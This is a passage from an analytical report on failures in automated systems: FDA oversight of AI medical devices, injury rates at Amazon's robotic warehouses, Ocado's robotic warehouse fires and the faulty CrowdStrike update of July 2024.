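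For example, the plan for a program that labels arteries on scans might allow the company to retrain it every six months, as long as each new version finds the carotid arteries at least as accurately as the last one on 300 scans that were not used to train it. A new feature that steered an instrument would fall outside the plan and need its own review. Even if a new version made no errors on the 300 scans, its true error rate could be as high as 1%, so the company would still need to monitor its performance after each release.

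The curette fault shows how such a plan could fail. Testing the AI's labels would not have caught an icon in the wrong place, and testing with one instrument might have missed an error that affected only another. Companies should repeat the accuracy tests with every supported instrument after each update, including updates meant to change only the AI. This would be slow, but the kind of robot already used to test TruDi could automate much of it.

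TruDi version 3 has no such plan. In February 2026, the FDA accepted one for Biosense Webster's Carto 3, which guides instruments inside the heart (FDA, 2026).

### Monitoring after the sale

An AI device can become less accurate even if nobody updates it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients. Companies' duties to report adverse events and corrections depend on somebody noticing a problem, and a gradual loss of accuracy may never produce an event that anyone would think to report.

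In January 2025, the FDA said in draft guidance that manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring their devices' performance after sale, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device center, said in 2026 that the final version was still to come, MedTech Dive reported. The FDA has placed it on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for documents the agency will publish if it has the resources. As of 2026, the FDA therefore encourages monitoring but does not generally require it, although the agency can set conditions for particular devices.

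The FDA is still asking basic questions about how to monitor AI devices. In autumn 2025, it requested comments on which measurements to use, where the data should come from and what should trigger a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers monitoring, among other topics, for devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). On that scale, TruDi would score low for independence and high for consequences. The FDA had received more than 500 comments on the paper by November, RAPS's *GenAI* reported.

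Staff cuts have made this work harder. Current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI specialists in one important unit were laid off or left in early 2025. Members of the unit used to try to "break" the AI in devices under review and check whether its performance got worse over time. The health department says that standards have not changed and that the FDA is still recruiting.

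*FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and hired ECRI, a patient-safety non-profit, to develop a surveillance system for them. If the system mainly collects more reports, it will have the same difficulty Reuters had with TruDi. It would be far more useful if it also recorded how often hospitals use each device, which software version they have and whether the AI was switched on.

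## Amazon's robotic warehouses: injuries and the pace of work

Every year, Amazon reports to OSHA the number of injuries at its American warehouses and the hours people worked there. Anyone can therefore calculate an injury rate, which outsiders could not do for TruDi. Amazon, its critics and academic researchers still disagree about whether robots have made the warehouses safer.

Collisions with robots are only a small part of the argument. Reveal's *Amazon’s robotic fulfillment centers have higher serious injury rates* (2020), an investigation based on internal company records, reports that Amazon itself attributed 74% of 2018 injuries among people who shelved and collected goods at robotic sites to ergonomic problems such as bending and excessive repetition.

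### From walking to standing still

In a traditional warehouse, workers called pickers walk along the shelves collecting the goods customers have ordered. Robert Morua, now an Amazon operations manager in Texas, told GeekWire that he used to walk 20 miles a night. In 2012, Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million. Kiva's squat robots carry whole racks of shelves to a picker, who stands at a fixed workstation. Other workers, called stowers, also stand at fixed workstations and fill the racks that the robots bring them.

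Pickers can handle far more goods when they don't have to walk. Reveal reported that Amazon had expected them to scan about 100 items an hour, and that the figure rose to as many as 400 at robotic sites. That cut the time for each item from 36 seconds, much of it spent walking, to as little as nine, nearly all of it spent reaching, grasping and scanning. Over nine hours of actual work, a picker at the highest rate scans 3,600 items instead of 900.

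Candice Dixon, a stower in California, had to shelve an item every 11 seconds. According to Anway on the labour-law blog OnLabor, she lifted nearly 100,000 items in two months and developed chronic pain and bulging discs in her back. Her doctor attributed the damage entirely to her job. Walking 20 miles is also exhausting, but it rests the arms and back between items.

The robots also make it easier to see who is falling behind. According to the Strategic Organizing Center's *Primed for Pain* (2021), a timer runs between scans, the system records a long gap as "time off task", and managers can discipline or fire workers for it. The center is a coalition of four labour unions, so it has an interest in the argument, but it took its injury figures from Amazon's reports to OSHA.

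George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* reports that researchers read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers and found people at robotic sites who described the work as "not physically exhausting" and better than at a traditional warehouse. Some of them also complained of burnout or said they "zone out".

### More injuries at robotic sites

Reveal's weekly records covered more than 150 warehouses from 2016 to 2019. Among warehouses shipping small and medium-sized items, the rate of serious injuries was more than 50% higher at those with robots than at those without. The Strategic Organizing Center found a similar gap in the OSHA data. In 2019, robotic warehouses of this kind had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers, about 54% more than the 5.1 at the others.

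The two analyses are not fully independent, because the coalition took most of its information about which sites had robots from Reveal, and both relied on Amazon's own injury records. The coalition compared 46 robotic sites with 20 others and left out 34 because it couldn't tell whether they had robots.

Amazon denied misleading anyone and said Reveal had mischaracterised the safety measure, Carrier Management reported. The company also argued that its injury rates look high because in 2016 it began recording every injury, however minor, while other employers underreport. That could explain part of the gap between Amazon and its competitors, but it can't easily explain why Amazon's robotic warehouses had higher rates than its other warehouses, unless the robotic ones kept better records.

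Robotic sites might have more injuries for reasons other than the robots. Before the Prime Day sale in 2019, Amazon brought 1,200 to 2,000 seasonal workers into each robotic site in one region, and its safety team called the influx a "high-risk" situation. Comparing a single site before and after it gets robots avoids some of this problem. In Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after the robots arrived, but Tracy is only one warehouse, and rates were rising across the company.

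During the pandemic, Amazon unintentionally tested whether the pace of work was causing injuries. It stopped disciplining people for low productivity in March 2020 and brought back a revised version of the policy in October. The rate of all recorded injuries at its warehouses fell from 9.0 per 100 workers in 2019 to 6.5 in 2020. The rate at robotic sites had been 44% higher than at comparable non-robotic sites, and this gap shrank to about 15%. It grew again to 28% in 2021, according to figures in the Strategic Organizing Center's *The Injury Machine*.

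We would expect this if the pace of work were causing many of the injuries. But Amazon also kept workers farther apart, allowed unlimited unpaid leave for a while and hired a huge number of new workers in 2020, so the easing of discipline can't explain all of the improvement.

### Amazon reports the opposite

In 2023, Amazon gave GeekWire figures showing that its robotic sites were now safer than its other sites. In 2022, the robotic sites' rate of recorded injuries was 15% lower, and their rate of injuries that kept people off work was 18% lower.

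Differences in definition don't explain the change from 28% higher in 2021 to 15% lower in 2022. Both figures cover all recordable injuries, meaning those that need more than first aid or that keep someone from their normal job. (The coalition labelled its 2021 rates "serious", but the parts of its chart add up to all injuries.)

The choice of sites might explain the different results. The coalition compared only warehouses for small and medium-sized items, and by 2021 just 14 of those in its comparison had no robots, so a few unusual sites could move the average. Amazon didn't disclose how many sites it had compared. If Amazon included warehouses for furniture and other bulky goods, which tend to have fewer robots and heavier lifting, its non-robotic group would look more dangerous.

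The 2021 rates show roughly how large this effect would have to be. Robotic sites had 7.3 injuries per 100 workers, and comparable sites without robots had 5.7. For 7.3 to be 15% lower than the non-robotic average, that average would have to be about 8.6. If bulky-goods warehouses accounted for half of the non-robotic work, their own rate would have to be about 11.5. That is high but not absurd, since Amazon's delivery stations had a rate of 9.5 in 2020.

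Amazon's robotic sites may also have improved. The company had redesigned workstations, and its software now prompted workers to put heavy items on shelves at a comfortable height. Nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the change was real without a list of the sites and several years of figures.

### Fewer severe injuries, more of the rest

In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) analyzed annual injury records from 141 Amazon warehouses for 2016 to 2020. They found that robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

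An injury counted as severe if the person missed days of work, for example after a bad fall or a broken bone. Non-severe injuries didn't lead to missed work. Many were sprains and strains after which the person moved to lighter duties.

To check whether pace was responsible, Burtch and colleagues compared sprains and strains with injuries such as cuts and fractures, at robotic and traditional sites, during ordinary weeks and busy periods such as Prime Day. Sprains and strains rose more than other injuries at robotic sites when the warehouses were busiest. If the cause were better record-keeping at robotic sites, recorded cuts should have risen too. The researchers concluded that the faster pace explained at least part of the increase in non-severe injuries.

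### "Serious" and "severe" mean different things

The unions and Reveal count an injury as serious if the worker misses work or goes on light duty. A strained shoulder that puts someone on light duty for a month therefore counts as serious in *Primed for Pain* but as non-severe in the academic study.

Suppose a warehouse has eight injuries a year per 100 workers, half of them severe. Three-quarters of the non-severe ones lead to light duty. Robots then have exactly the effects that Burtch and colleagues estimated:

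| Injuries per 100 workers | Before robots | After robots | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (missed work) | 4.0 | 2.4 | −40% |
| Non-severe | 4.0 | 7.1 | +77% |
| All injuries | 8.0 | 9.5 | +19% |
| "Serious" as the unions count them | 7.0 | 7.7 | +10% |

Amazon could truthfully report a 40% fall in injuries causing missed work, and a union a 10% rise in serious injuries.

The total rises only if severe injuries initially make up less than about two-thirds of all injuries. Across Amazon in 2017, people missed work after 68% of injuries. At that share, the same two percentage changes would reduce the total by about 3%. At the 2020 share of 40%, they would increase it by 30%.

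That share fell so quickly partly because Amazon's "temporary light duty" programme gave injured workers other tasks, such as tagging photos to train machine-learning software. In an August 2019 email that Reveal obtained, the safety director for robotic warehouses wrote that the programme could cut lost-time injuries and compensation costs by 70%. Workers may well prefer this, because they keep their regular pay. But injuries that would have counted as severe are then counted as non-severe, even though the workers are hurt just as badly.

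It also makes the 40% reduction harder to interpret. If robotic sites used light duty more than the others, some of the "missing" severe injuries would simply have moved into the other category. The coalition's figures suggest that they did use it more:

| Injuries per 100 workers | Robotic sites | Other sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed work, 2019 | 4.6 | 3.7 | +24% |
| Light duty, 2019 | 3.3 | 1.5 | +120% |
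| Missed work, 2020 | 1.7 | 2.3 | −26% |
| Light duty, 2020 | 3.8 | 2.5 | +52% |

In 2020, 69% of the serious injuries at robotic sites led to light duty, compared with 52% at other sites. This could be because the injuries at robotic sites were milder or because managers there were keener to use the light-duty programme, and the figures fit either explanation.

Another problem is that the coalition's figures show more injuries causing missed work at robotic sites in 2019, while Burtch and colleagues found that robots were associated with far fewer over the whole period. Their study covered about twice as many warehouses and may have adjusted for differences between sites that a simple comparison ignores. This may explain the conflicting results, but it isn't clear that it does.

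The term "non-severe" can also mislead. In 2021, Amazon warehouse workers with what the unions count as a serious injury spent an average of 62 days off work or on light duty, compared with 44 at other companies. Three-quarters of those Amazon injuries were light-duty cases, so many of the injuries the study would call non-severe must have lasted for weeks.

Official records miss some harm. In a survey by researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, 69% of Amazon warehouse workers said they had taken unpaid time off because of pain or exhaustion from the job, and 34% had done so at least three times (Day, 2023). These figures aren't comparable with injury rates, since exhaustion isn't a recordable injury. *Pain Points*, the survey report (Gutelius and Pinto, 2023), has a section on why its rates are so much higher than OSHA's.

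Comparisons with other employers also depend on how the comparison group is defined. The Strategic Organizing Center's *In Denial* (2023) reports that Amazon had 6.6 serious injuries per 100 warehouse workers in 2022, while other companies had 3.2. But Amazon employs 37% of American warehouse workers, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Amazon's Outsized Role* (2024), so including Amazon raises the industry average. On these figures, Amazon's rate is about twice that of other companies but only about 1.5 times the industry average. Neither ratio is strong evidence about the effect of robots, because Amazon differs from its competitors in many other ways.

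### What Amazon's own researchers recommended

Amazon's safety staff knew about the injuries and tried to reduce them. One trial followed a 2015 suggestion from OSHA and moved people between jobs during the day so that they didn't repeat the same motion for ten hours. Injuries fell, but half of the trial sites stopped the rotation during the week of Prime Day 2019, when people were working the longest hours. Another trial blocked off the highest and lowest shelves, but five of its six warehouses suspended it before Prime Day.

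In December 2024, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, a report by the Senate HELP Committee's Democratic-aligned majority staff under Senator Bernie Sanders, made two later studies public. One of them, Project Elderwand, estimated in 2021 that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before the risk of a lower-back injury increased. The committee found that Amazon never set rules to keep people below that number because of the possible effect on "customer experience", according to The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*.

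If each item takes one movement, a picker handling 400 items an hour reaches 1,940 movements in less than five hours. At the old rate of 100 items an hour, a picker would not reach that number in the whole shift.

Project Soteria examined the pandemic policies of 2020 and found that pausing discipline for slow work and giving people more time off both lowered the risk of injury. The team asked Amazon to keep both policies. Company leaders refused because this might "negatively impact" productivity, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

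Amazon replied that the committee had tried "to collect information and twist it to support a false narrative". Common Dreams reported that Amazon called the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and said Elderwand merely showed that the company regularly reviews its safety processes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, objected that the committee had relied mainly on interviews with individual workers.

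The Chamber's objection applies to the workers' stories but not to Amazon's internal studies. Amazon may be right about Soteria, since so much else changed in 2020. It could have settled the question by keeping the policies at a random selection of warehouses and comparing injuries there with injuries elsewhere. Its answer on Elderwand is weaker, because reviewing a hazard doesn't protect workers unless the company acts on the result.

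### Inspections and a settlement

OSHA has specific rules for machine guards and lockout but none for repetitive work, so it has to rely on the "general duty clause", which broadly requires employers to protect employees from recognised serious hazards. In January 2023, it used the clause to cite Amazon after inspections in Florida, Illinois and New York, according to the US Department of Labor's *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*.

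Starting in 2021, Washington State inspectors cited several Amazon warehouses, naming the "very high pace of work" and the monitoring and discipline systems as causes of injury. Amazon disputed the allegations and appealed. In 2020, the state had also given warehouses like Amazon's their own workers' compensation insurance class and assigned the extra cost of their injuries to that class, according to testimony published by the House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. This gives employers a financial reason to prevent injuries, but premiums that depend on compensation claims also reward employers for moving injured workers to light duty.

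The federal cases ended in a settlement on December 19, 2024, shortly before trials in ten of them were due to begin. Amazon agreed to an ergonomics programme covering all its fulfilment centers, sorting centers and delivery stations, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Settles with Amazon Over Ergonomic Risk* (2024). It also agreed to pay $145,000, which is less than three minutes of profit at its 2021 level. Plant Services' *Amazon to pay $145K penalty and create corporate-wide ergonomic program* reports both the payment and the government's ability to enforce the agreement in court.

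The company-wide programme matters far more than the penalty, because ten separate trials could have changed ten warehouses at most. How much it helps will depend on whether it covers the pace of work as well as the height of the shelves. A better workstation makes each movement safer, but some of that benefit is lost if people then have to make more movements.

### Laws on work quotas

California passed AB 701 in September 2021, and its supporters cited Amazon's work speeds as a main reason. The law requires large warehouse employers to describe their quotas to workers in writing, and they can't enforce a quota that prevents someone from taking a break, using the toilet or following safety rules. Legislators in other states, including Minnesota and Washington, soon introduced similar bills.

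These rules deal with the worst abuses and give workers something to show an inspector. But the California law doesn't set a maximum speed. An employer could disclose a rate of 400 items an hour, allow every break and still push workers past Elderwand's limit before mid-afternoon. A limit on repetitive movements per shift would address the injury more directly, although the safe number must vary with the person, the weight of the items and the height of the shelf.

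Enforcement also depends on people being willing to complain. In 2026, union members at an Amazon warehouse in New York won a state investigation after saying the company had ignored state safety laws, according to Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*. Workers without a union, especially seasonal workers, may find that harder.

### When AI sets the pace

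The dispute continues. In October 2026, International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* reported an expert's warning that the robots could "dictate the pace of work". Amazon says DeepFleet, its AI model for robot traffic, reduces the robots' travel time, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*.

Shorter robot journeys save energy and speed up deliveries, but they may also remove the pauses in which a worker waits for the next rack. If someone handles an item every 11 seconds and better routing cuts the average wait by one second, the rate rises from 327 to 360 items an hour, or almost 300 extra items in nine hours of work. This can happen without a manager raising a quota, and the engineers who improved the routing may never have considered the strain on workers' shoulders.

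Amazon is also developing Project Eluna, which Greenawalt describes as an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make better-informed decisions. Such a system could recommend moving tired pickers to another job or keeping the fastest ones where they are. Its recommendations will depend largely on whether its designers make it account for injuries as well as the number of parcels handled.

Newer robots could remove the problem by doing the picking themselves. Joseph Quinlivan, Amazon's vice president of global robotics, said the newer machines would automate ten times as many rote tasks as the previous generation (Schwartz, 2025, *Meet the growing army of Amazon robots working alongside humans*). In 2023, Amazon said its Sparrow arm could handle about 65% of the products in its inventory. If robots take the easy items and leave people the heavy or awkwardly shaped ones, each remaining pick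 will be harder, and managers will need to lower the expected rate.

Software could help enforce a safe pace too. At one Texas warehouse, it already interrupts people at set times to lead them through stretches. Since Amazon's computers record every scan, they could estimate how many movements each person has made and send the next rack to another worker when someone nears a limit. Amazon could test this cheaply by introducing it at some warehouses before others and publishing the number of injuries at each, including those that led only to light duty.

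## Ocado's robotic warehouse fires

Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology to other supermarkets, has had serious fires at two robotic warehouses. A fire in February 2019 destroyed its building in Andover, Hampshire, and another in July 2021 damaged less than 1% of the storage area at Erith in south-east London. Ocado packs its goods into a solid block that nobody can walk into, whereas Amazon's warehouses, where robots bring shelves to people, still have open floor between the racks.

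### A block of crates with robots on top

The block is a metal frame, called a grid, filled with columns of open plastic crates. Battery-powered robots drive on rails across the top. A robot stops above a column, lowers a grabber and lifts out the top crate. If the goods it needs are further down, robots first move the upper crates to other columns. The robot then carries the right crate to a workstation, where a person takes out the item a customer ordered.

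At Erith, the columns are up to 21 crates deep and each of the two grids is the size of three football pitches, according to Ingenia's *Hives of activity*. One control system directs all the robots and communicates with each of them ten times a second. The robots pass each other with less than 10 mm to spare, so the system reserves each grid square for one robot at a time. In principle, this prevents collisions even when a robot breaks down. Because sites share the system, one software fault could affect many of them.

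Andover was an older warehouse that Ocado had converted. It had one grid for chilled food and one for "ambient" goods, which don't need refrigeration. Each was about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high, according to Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019). The building had no openings high up, to protect the food from outside influences.

### The first hour at Andover

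The fire began when an electrical fault in a battery charging unit at the edge of the ambient grid set fire to a robot's plastic lid, which served no practical purpose. Euronews (2019) reported that Ocado, its insurer FM Global and the fire service reached this conclusion about the cause together. Ocado had an interest in the result, and FM Global had designed the sprinklers, but the fire service also had security camera footage of the ignition.

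The fire service used the footage to reconstruct what happened on February 5:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:41 a.m. | The robot catches fire while charging |
| 2:15 a.m. | An engineer sees the fire, and staff try to put it out |
| 2:26 a.m. | The sprinklers come on |
| Soon afterwards | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
| About 2:45 a.m. | Staff call the fire service |

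The warehouse had a system that continuously sampled the air for smoke, but it failed to detect the fire. Nobody knew about the fire for 34 minutes, and staff then took another half an hour to call for help.

The fire service called the five minutes without sprinklers a significant factor because the fire grew considerably during that time. This may be right, but its report was also meant to reassure the fire authority that its policy of promoting sprinklers was still sound. That policy would have been harder to defend if the sprinklers had failed without anyone touching them. The fire had been burning for 45 minutes when the sprinklers first came on, and it may already have been too big for them.

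### Four days of firefighting

At first, firefighters seemed to have the fire under control. The next morning, Ocado Group told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed". It had spread overnight, and part of the roof had collapsed.

The crews' main problem was reaching the fire. It was deep inside a grid that Ocado had not designed for people to enter, and the crews had to cut holes in the roof, according to The National. Hoses, foam and a high-pressure water lance all failed. Some firefighters said that robots kept moving around the grid while crews worked, according to The Times' *Ocado robots at Andover warehouse ‘hampered’ firefighters*.

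BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reported that more than 300 firefighters were at the scene at the height of the fire. About 100 residents had to leave their homes because a three-tonne cylinder of toxic ammonia was at risk of exploding. Four firefighters needed treatment for minor smoke inhalation. The fire service handed the site back on February 8.

Ocado Group's *Final Results* (2020) put the costs at £111.8 million, including the assets it had lost. The company also lost about 10% of its sales capacity and another 10% that it had expected to grow into. It reported £23.8 million of insurance money for that year and a further £99.9 million for the next. Together these payments exceed the costs, but they also covered lost business. The rebuilt warehouse didn't open until summer 2021.

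In a second paper, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019), the chief fire officer found it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented". That is a convincing defence of the crews, who arrived more than an hour late through no fault of their own. It is much less convincing for the night as a whole, because a working smoke detector might have brought someone to the fire while only a single robot at the edge of the grid was burning.

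### How one burning robot became a burning building

In an ordinary warehouse, forklift aisles separate the racks, so a fire has to cross a gap to spread. The aisles also let people in with a hose. Ocado's grid has no aisles, and its plastic crates add fuel. The International Code Council's *The warehouse of the future… today* explains that sprinklers also work less well in such grids, because the narrow spaces between columns let little water through and the open crates catch much of what falls on them.

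A rough calculation shows how much the crates could delay the water. If sprinklers deliver 2 cm of water a minute and each crate has 15 cm of empty space above the goods, the top crate would take seven and a half minutes to overflow. If water could reach the bottom of a 21-crate column only by filling each crate in turn, it would take more than two and a half hours. The real delay would be shorter because some water runs down the gaps and crates melt, but a fire near the bottom could still burn for a long time under working sprinklers.

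The middle of an Andover grid was also hard to reach, because it was 40 metres from the nearest edge and crates filled the whole distance. To get there from the floor, firefighters would have to take the grid apart column by column. *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* (2024), a guide for fire departments, warns them to check first that no robot is above them, since each robot in its example weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg). The crates they remove may also be full of water.

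Ocado's grid keeps people out to make room for more crates, whereas the fences around industrial robots do so for safety. With few people nearby to smell smoke, automatic detection is much more important than in a warehouse where pickers walk the aisles all night.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation for accidents in such systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He focused on complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't expect and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack for anyone to intervene.

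Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however hard people try to prevent them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. Extra safeguards may not solve the problem, since each one adds another part that can fail or confuse people.

Andover had both properties to some degree. Closed walls protected the food, tight stacking saved space, and a grid without walkways suited the robots. Each choice was reasonable, but together they helped hide a fire and then kept firefighters away from it. The fire could also spread directly from one crate to the next.

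Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, objected in 1999 that Perrow's theory applies to very few accidents. In 2001, he argued that it doesn't even fit Three Mile Island, which he blamed on ordinary management failures. His argument also fits Andover well. It isn't hard to foresee that a faulty charger might ignite a plastic lid above thousands of plastic crates. Staff also had half an hour to call for help, so the system was coupled loosely enough for people to intervene.

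Perrow might have agreed, because he distinguished accidents in which one failure leads to others in a predictable order from "system accidents", in which several failures combine unexpectedly. The Andover fire looks closer to the first kind, and calling it inevitable would understate Ocado's responsibility. The theory still helps designers consider how much time people will have to respond when something goes wrong.

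### Erith, two years later

On July 16, 2021, three robots collided on the grid at Erith and started a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) doesn't explain how this happened in a system designed to prevent collisions. The sprinklers came on, and about 800 staff left the building before firefighters arrived, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Nobody was hurt.

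| | Andover | Erith |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Charging fault | Collision of three robots |
| Call to fire service | 2:45 a.m. (approx.), an hour after ignition | 12:42 p.m. |
| Firefighters | More than 300 at the peak | About 100 |
| Duration | Four days | Under control in about 13.5 hours |
| Damage | Entire building | Less than 1% of the grid |

Ocado credited fire protection measures, many of them introduced after its 2019 safety review. They probably helped, but the two fires differed in other ways. The Erith fire began in the middle of a working day, with hundreds of people in the building who might notice it. The Erith warehouse was also newer and purpose-built. The fire there was not easy to put out, however, since the London crews described it as very deep-seated, as the Hampshire crews had described theirs.

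Even this much smaller fire cost an estimated £35 million in lost revenue, according to InternetRetailing's *Erith fulfilment centre fire costs Ocado an estimated £35m in lost revenue* (2021). Although 99% of the grid at Erith was undamaged, staff couldn't simply walk in and collect the groceries by hand, as they could have done in the undamaged aisles of a traditional warehouse. Vans left the site again after two days with orders from other warehouses, and the grid began filling orders the following week.

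### New robots and better detection

After the Andover fire, Ocado removed the plastic lids from its robots, which did not make them less efficient. It added smoke detectors near possible sources of fire and planned to fit its ambient grids with heat sensors, which the chilled grids already had. Logistics Manager's *Ocado fire caused by battery charger fault* reported that the faulty type of charger had been used only at Andover.

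Removing the lids was the best of these changes because it took away flammable material and didn't depend on anyone noticing a fire. But the batteries and plastic crates remained, and the Erith fire started without a charging fault. Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, then blamed the "old robot" design for the fires. "With the new robots, nothing would have happened," he said, according to Grocery Gazette's *Ocado pledges to stop robots burning down warehouses*. The company had stopped shipping the old robots to its retail customers that year.

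Steiner may be right about those faults, but new robots can fail in new ways. The later record is moderately encouraging. Ocado had two serious fires when only a handful of these warehouses were open, and many more have opened since. If the risk per warehouse had stayed the same, there would probably have been several more large fires, but none on the scale of Andover appears to have become public. Small fires that staff put out are much harder for outsiders to count.

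### What insurers ask for

FM Global's *Protect Your Warehouse From Emerging Fire Risks* promoted guidelines for automated warehouses in 2018, so the industry knew about the general danger before the Andover fire. According to the International Code Council, warehouse automation has developed faster than building and fire codes, and insurers' requirements have filled the gap.

Some current advice would have addressed the failures at Andover almost point by point. *Top-loading automated storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2025), from the Nordic insurer If, advises against charging robots above combustible goods. It also recommends that alarms go automatically to the fire brigade or to a control centre that is always staffed, and that staff leave the sprinklers on until a firefighter on the floor has reached the source of the fire, unless the officer in charge decides otherwise.

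If also recommends putting the grid in its own fire compartment, ideally behind walls that can resist a fire for two hours. This protects the rest of the building, but a fire could still destroy the whole grid. One of the sample plans in *Top–Loading ASRS Pre-incident Planning* therefore leaves four-foot (1.2-metre) gaps without crates inside the grid to slow the spread. Three such gaps across a grid as long as Andover's would divide it into four parts and use only 3% of its length. They wouldn't stop a fire as a wall would, but it seems worth losing that space for a better chance of saving three-quarters of the stock.

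The same plan has two safe states for the robots. If detectors sense smoke above the grid, the robots drive back to a docking area with no crates beneath it. If the smoke is at the charging station, the system switches off the chargers and stops the robots where they are so that they don't drive towards the fire. Always stopping the robots in place could leave batteries on top of burning crates, although it would be simpler.

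### A can of bear repellent

Ordinary goods can also become dangerous when a machine damages them. On December 5, 2018, an automated machine at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, punctured a nine-ounce (255-gram) can of bear repellent, a type of pepper spray. The fumes sent 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition, and another 30 needed treatment at the scene (Youn, 2018). The first emergency call came at 8:50 a.m., and staff were back at work by about 10:30 (Fortune, 2018).

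The accident doesn't prove that automation made the warehouse more dangerous, since a person can drop a can too. But a person can also read the label and handle the can with more care, which a machine will do only if its designers have specified which products are hazardous. The control system at Erith arranges crates mainly by when they will probably be needed, not by what they contain. This is efficient, but without an extra rule the system could put flammable products next to each other or in the middle of the grid.

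Aerosols, flammable liquids and lithium-ion batteries should be stored in these grids only under specific conditions, according to If. Fire and Rescue NSW, the fire service in New South Wales, Australia, went further in *Automatic storage and retrieval systems (ASRS)* (2024) and opposed storing any flammable goods in them. By December 2024 it had softened its position, and it now asks builders to address the risks and document how they did so.

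## The CrowdStrike outage: one faulty update across hospitals, factories and freight

The fire at Andover destroyed one building because it could only spread to things near it, but a software fault can stop work in thousands of buildings at once if they all install the same update. On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services.

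### Security software in the core of Windows

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of an attack and blocks whatever looks malicious. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the whole machine. This lets Falcon see what every other program is doing and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It also makes Falcon harder for an attacker to switch off.

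Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that the disadvantage of running software in the kernel is that Windows has few ways to contain a fault there. Windows can close a word processor that crashes and keep running, but a program that crashes in the kernel can crash Windows too.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated Falcon. It released new versions of the program in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It also sent small files that the program used to detect new attack techniques. These went to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay on older versions.

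CrowdStrike used the second route to send updates quickly. Security companies sometimes release several a day, according to Fortune (2024), because attackers keep changing their methods. CrowdStrike also regarded the files as configuration data, not code. That was technically correct, but a program in the kernel acted on the data, so a bad file could do as much damage as bad code.

### The missing twenty-first value

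CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when a new version of Falcon added a way to detect attacks through "named pipes", which programs use to pass data to each other. The feature's definition listed 21 values to check, but Falcon supplied only 20.

The mistake stayed hidden because the first files contained a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never needed to read the missing value. CrowdStrike released four such sets of instructions in March and April, and all of them worked.

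At 04:09 UTC on July 19, CrowdStrike released two more detection rules for its Falcon security software. One required Falcon to check the 21st value in a list that held only 20. The next time Windows notified Falcon of activity on a named pipe, Falcon tried to read the missing value, went past the end of the list into other memory and crashed the computer.

Several checks could have caught the mistake:

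| Check | Why it missed the mistake | What CrowdStrike changed |
|---|---|---|
| Building the program | Nothing compared the number of values defined with the number supplied | Automatic comparison |
| Automated tests | All 12 test cases used a wildcard for the 21st value | Tests with specific values in every field |
| Stress test | It covered the new feature once, not each later set of instructions | Tests for every new set |
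| Validation before release | The validator assumed the program would supply 21 values | A check against the number actually supplied |
| Reading the file on a customer's computer | Falcon didn't check that the 21st value existed | A check before reading |

Any one of these changes would probably have prevented the outage. The five checks were not independent, so they gave less protection than their number suggested. The validator, for example, compared the new file with the definition that contained the mistake, so it was bound to approve the file. The four earlier successes were also weak evidence, since none had used the faulty part.

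CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were off or offline that whole time were unaffected. It was the middle of the night in the United States, when many office computers are off but hospitals, airlines and factories with night shifts are still using theirs. The outage may therefore have disrupted physical work more than one at noon would have.

### Repairs by hand

Withdrawing the file did little for computers that had already crashed. The file was still on their disks, and Falcon loads early when a computer starts up, so many crashed again when they restarted, before they could receive a correction.

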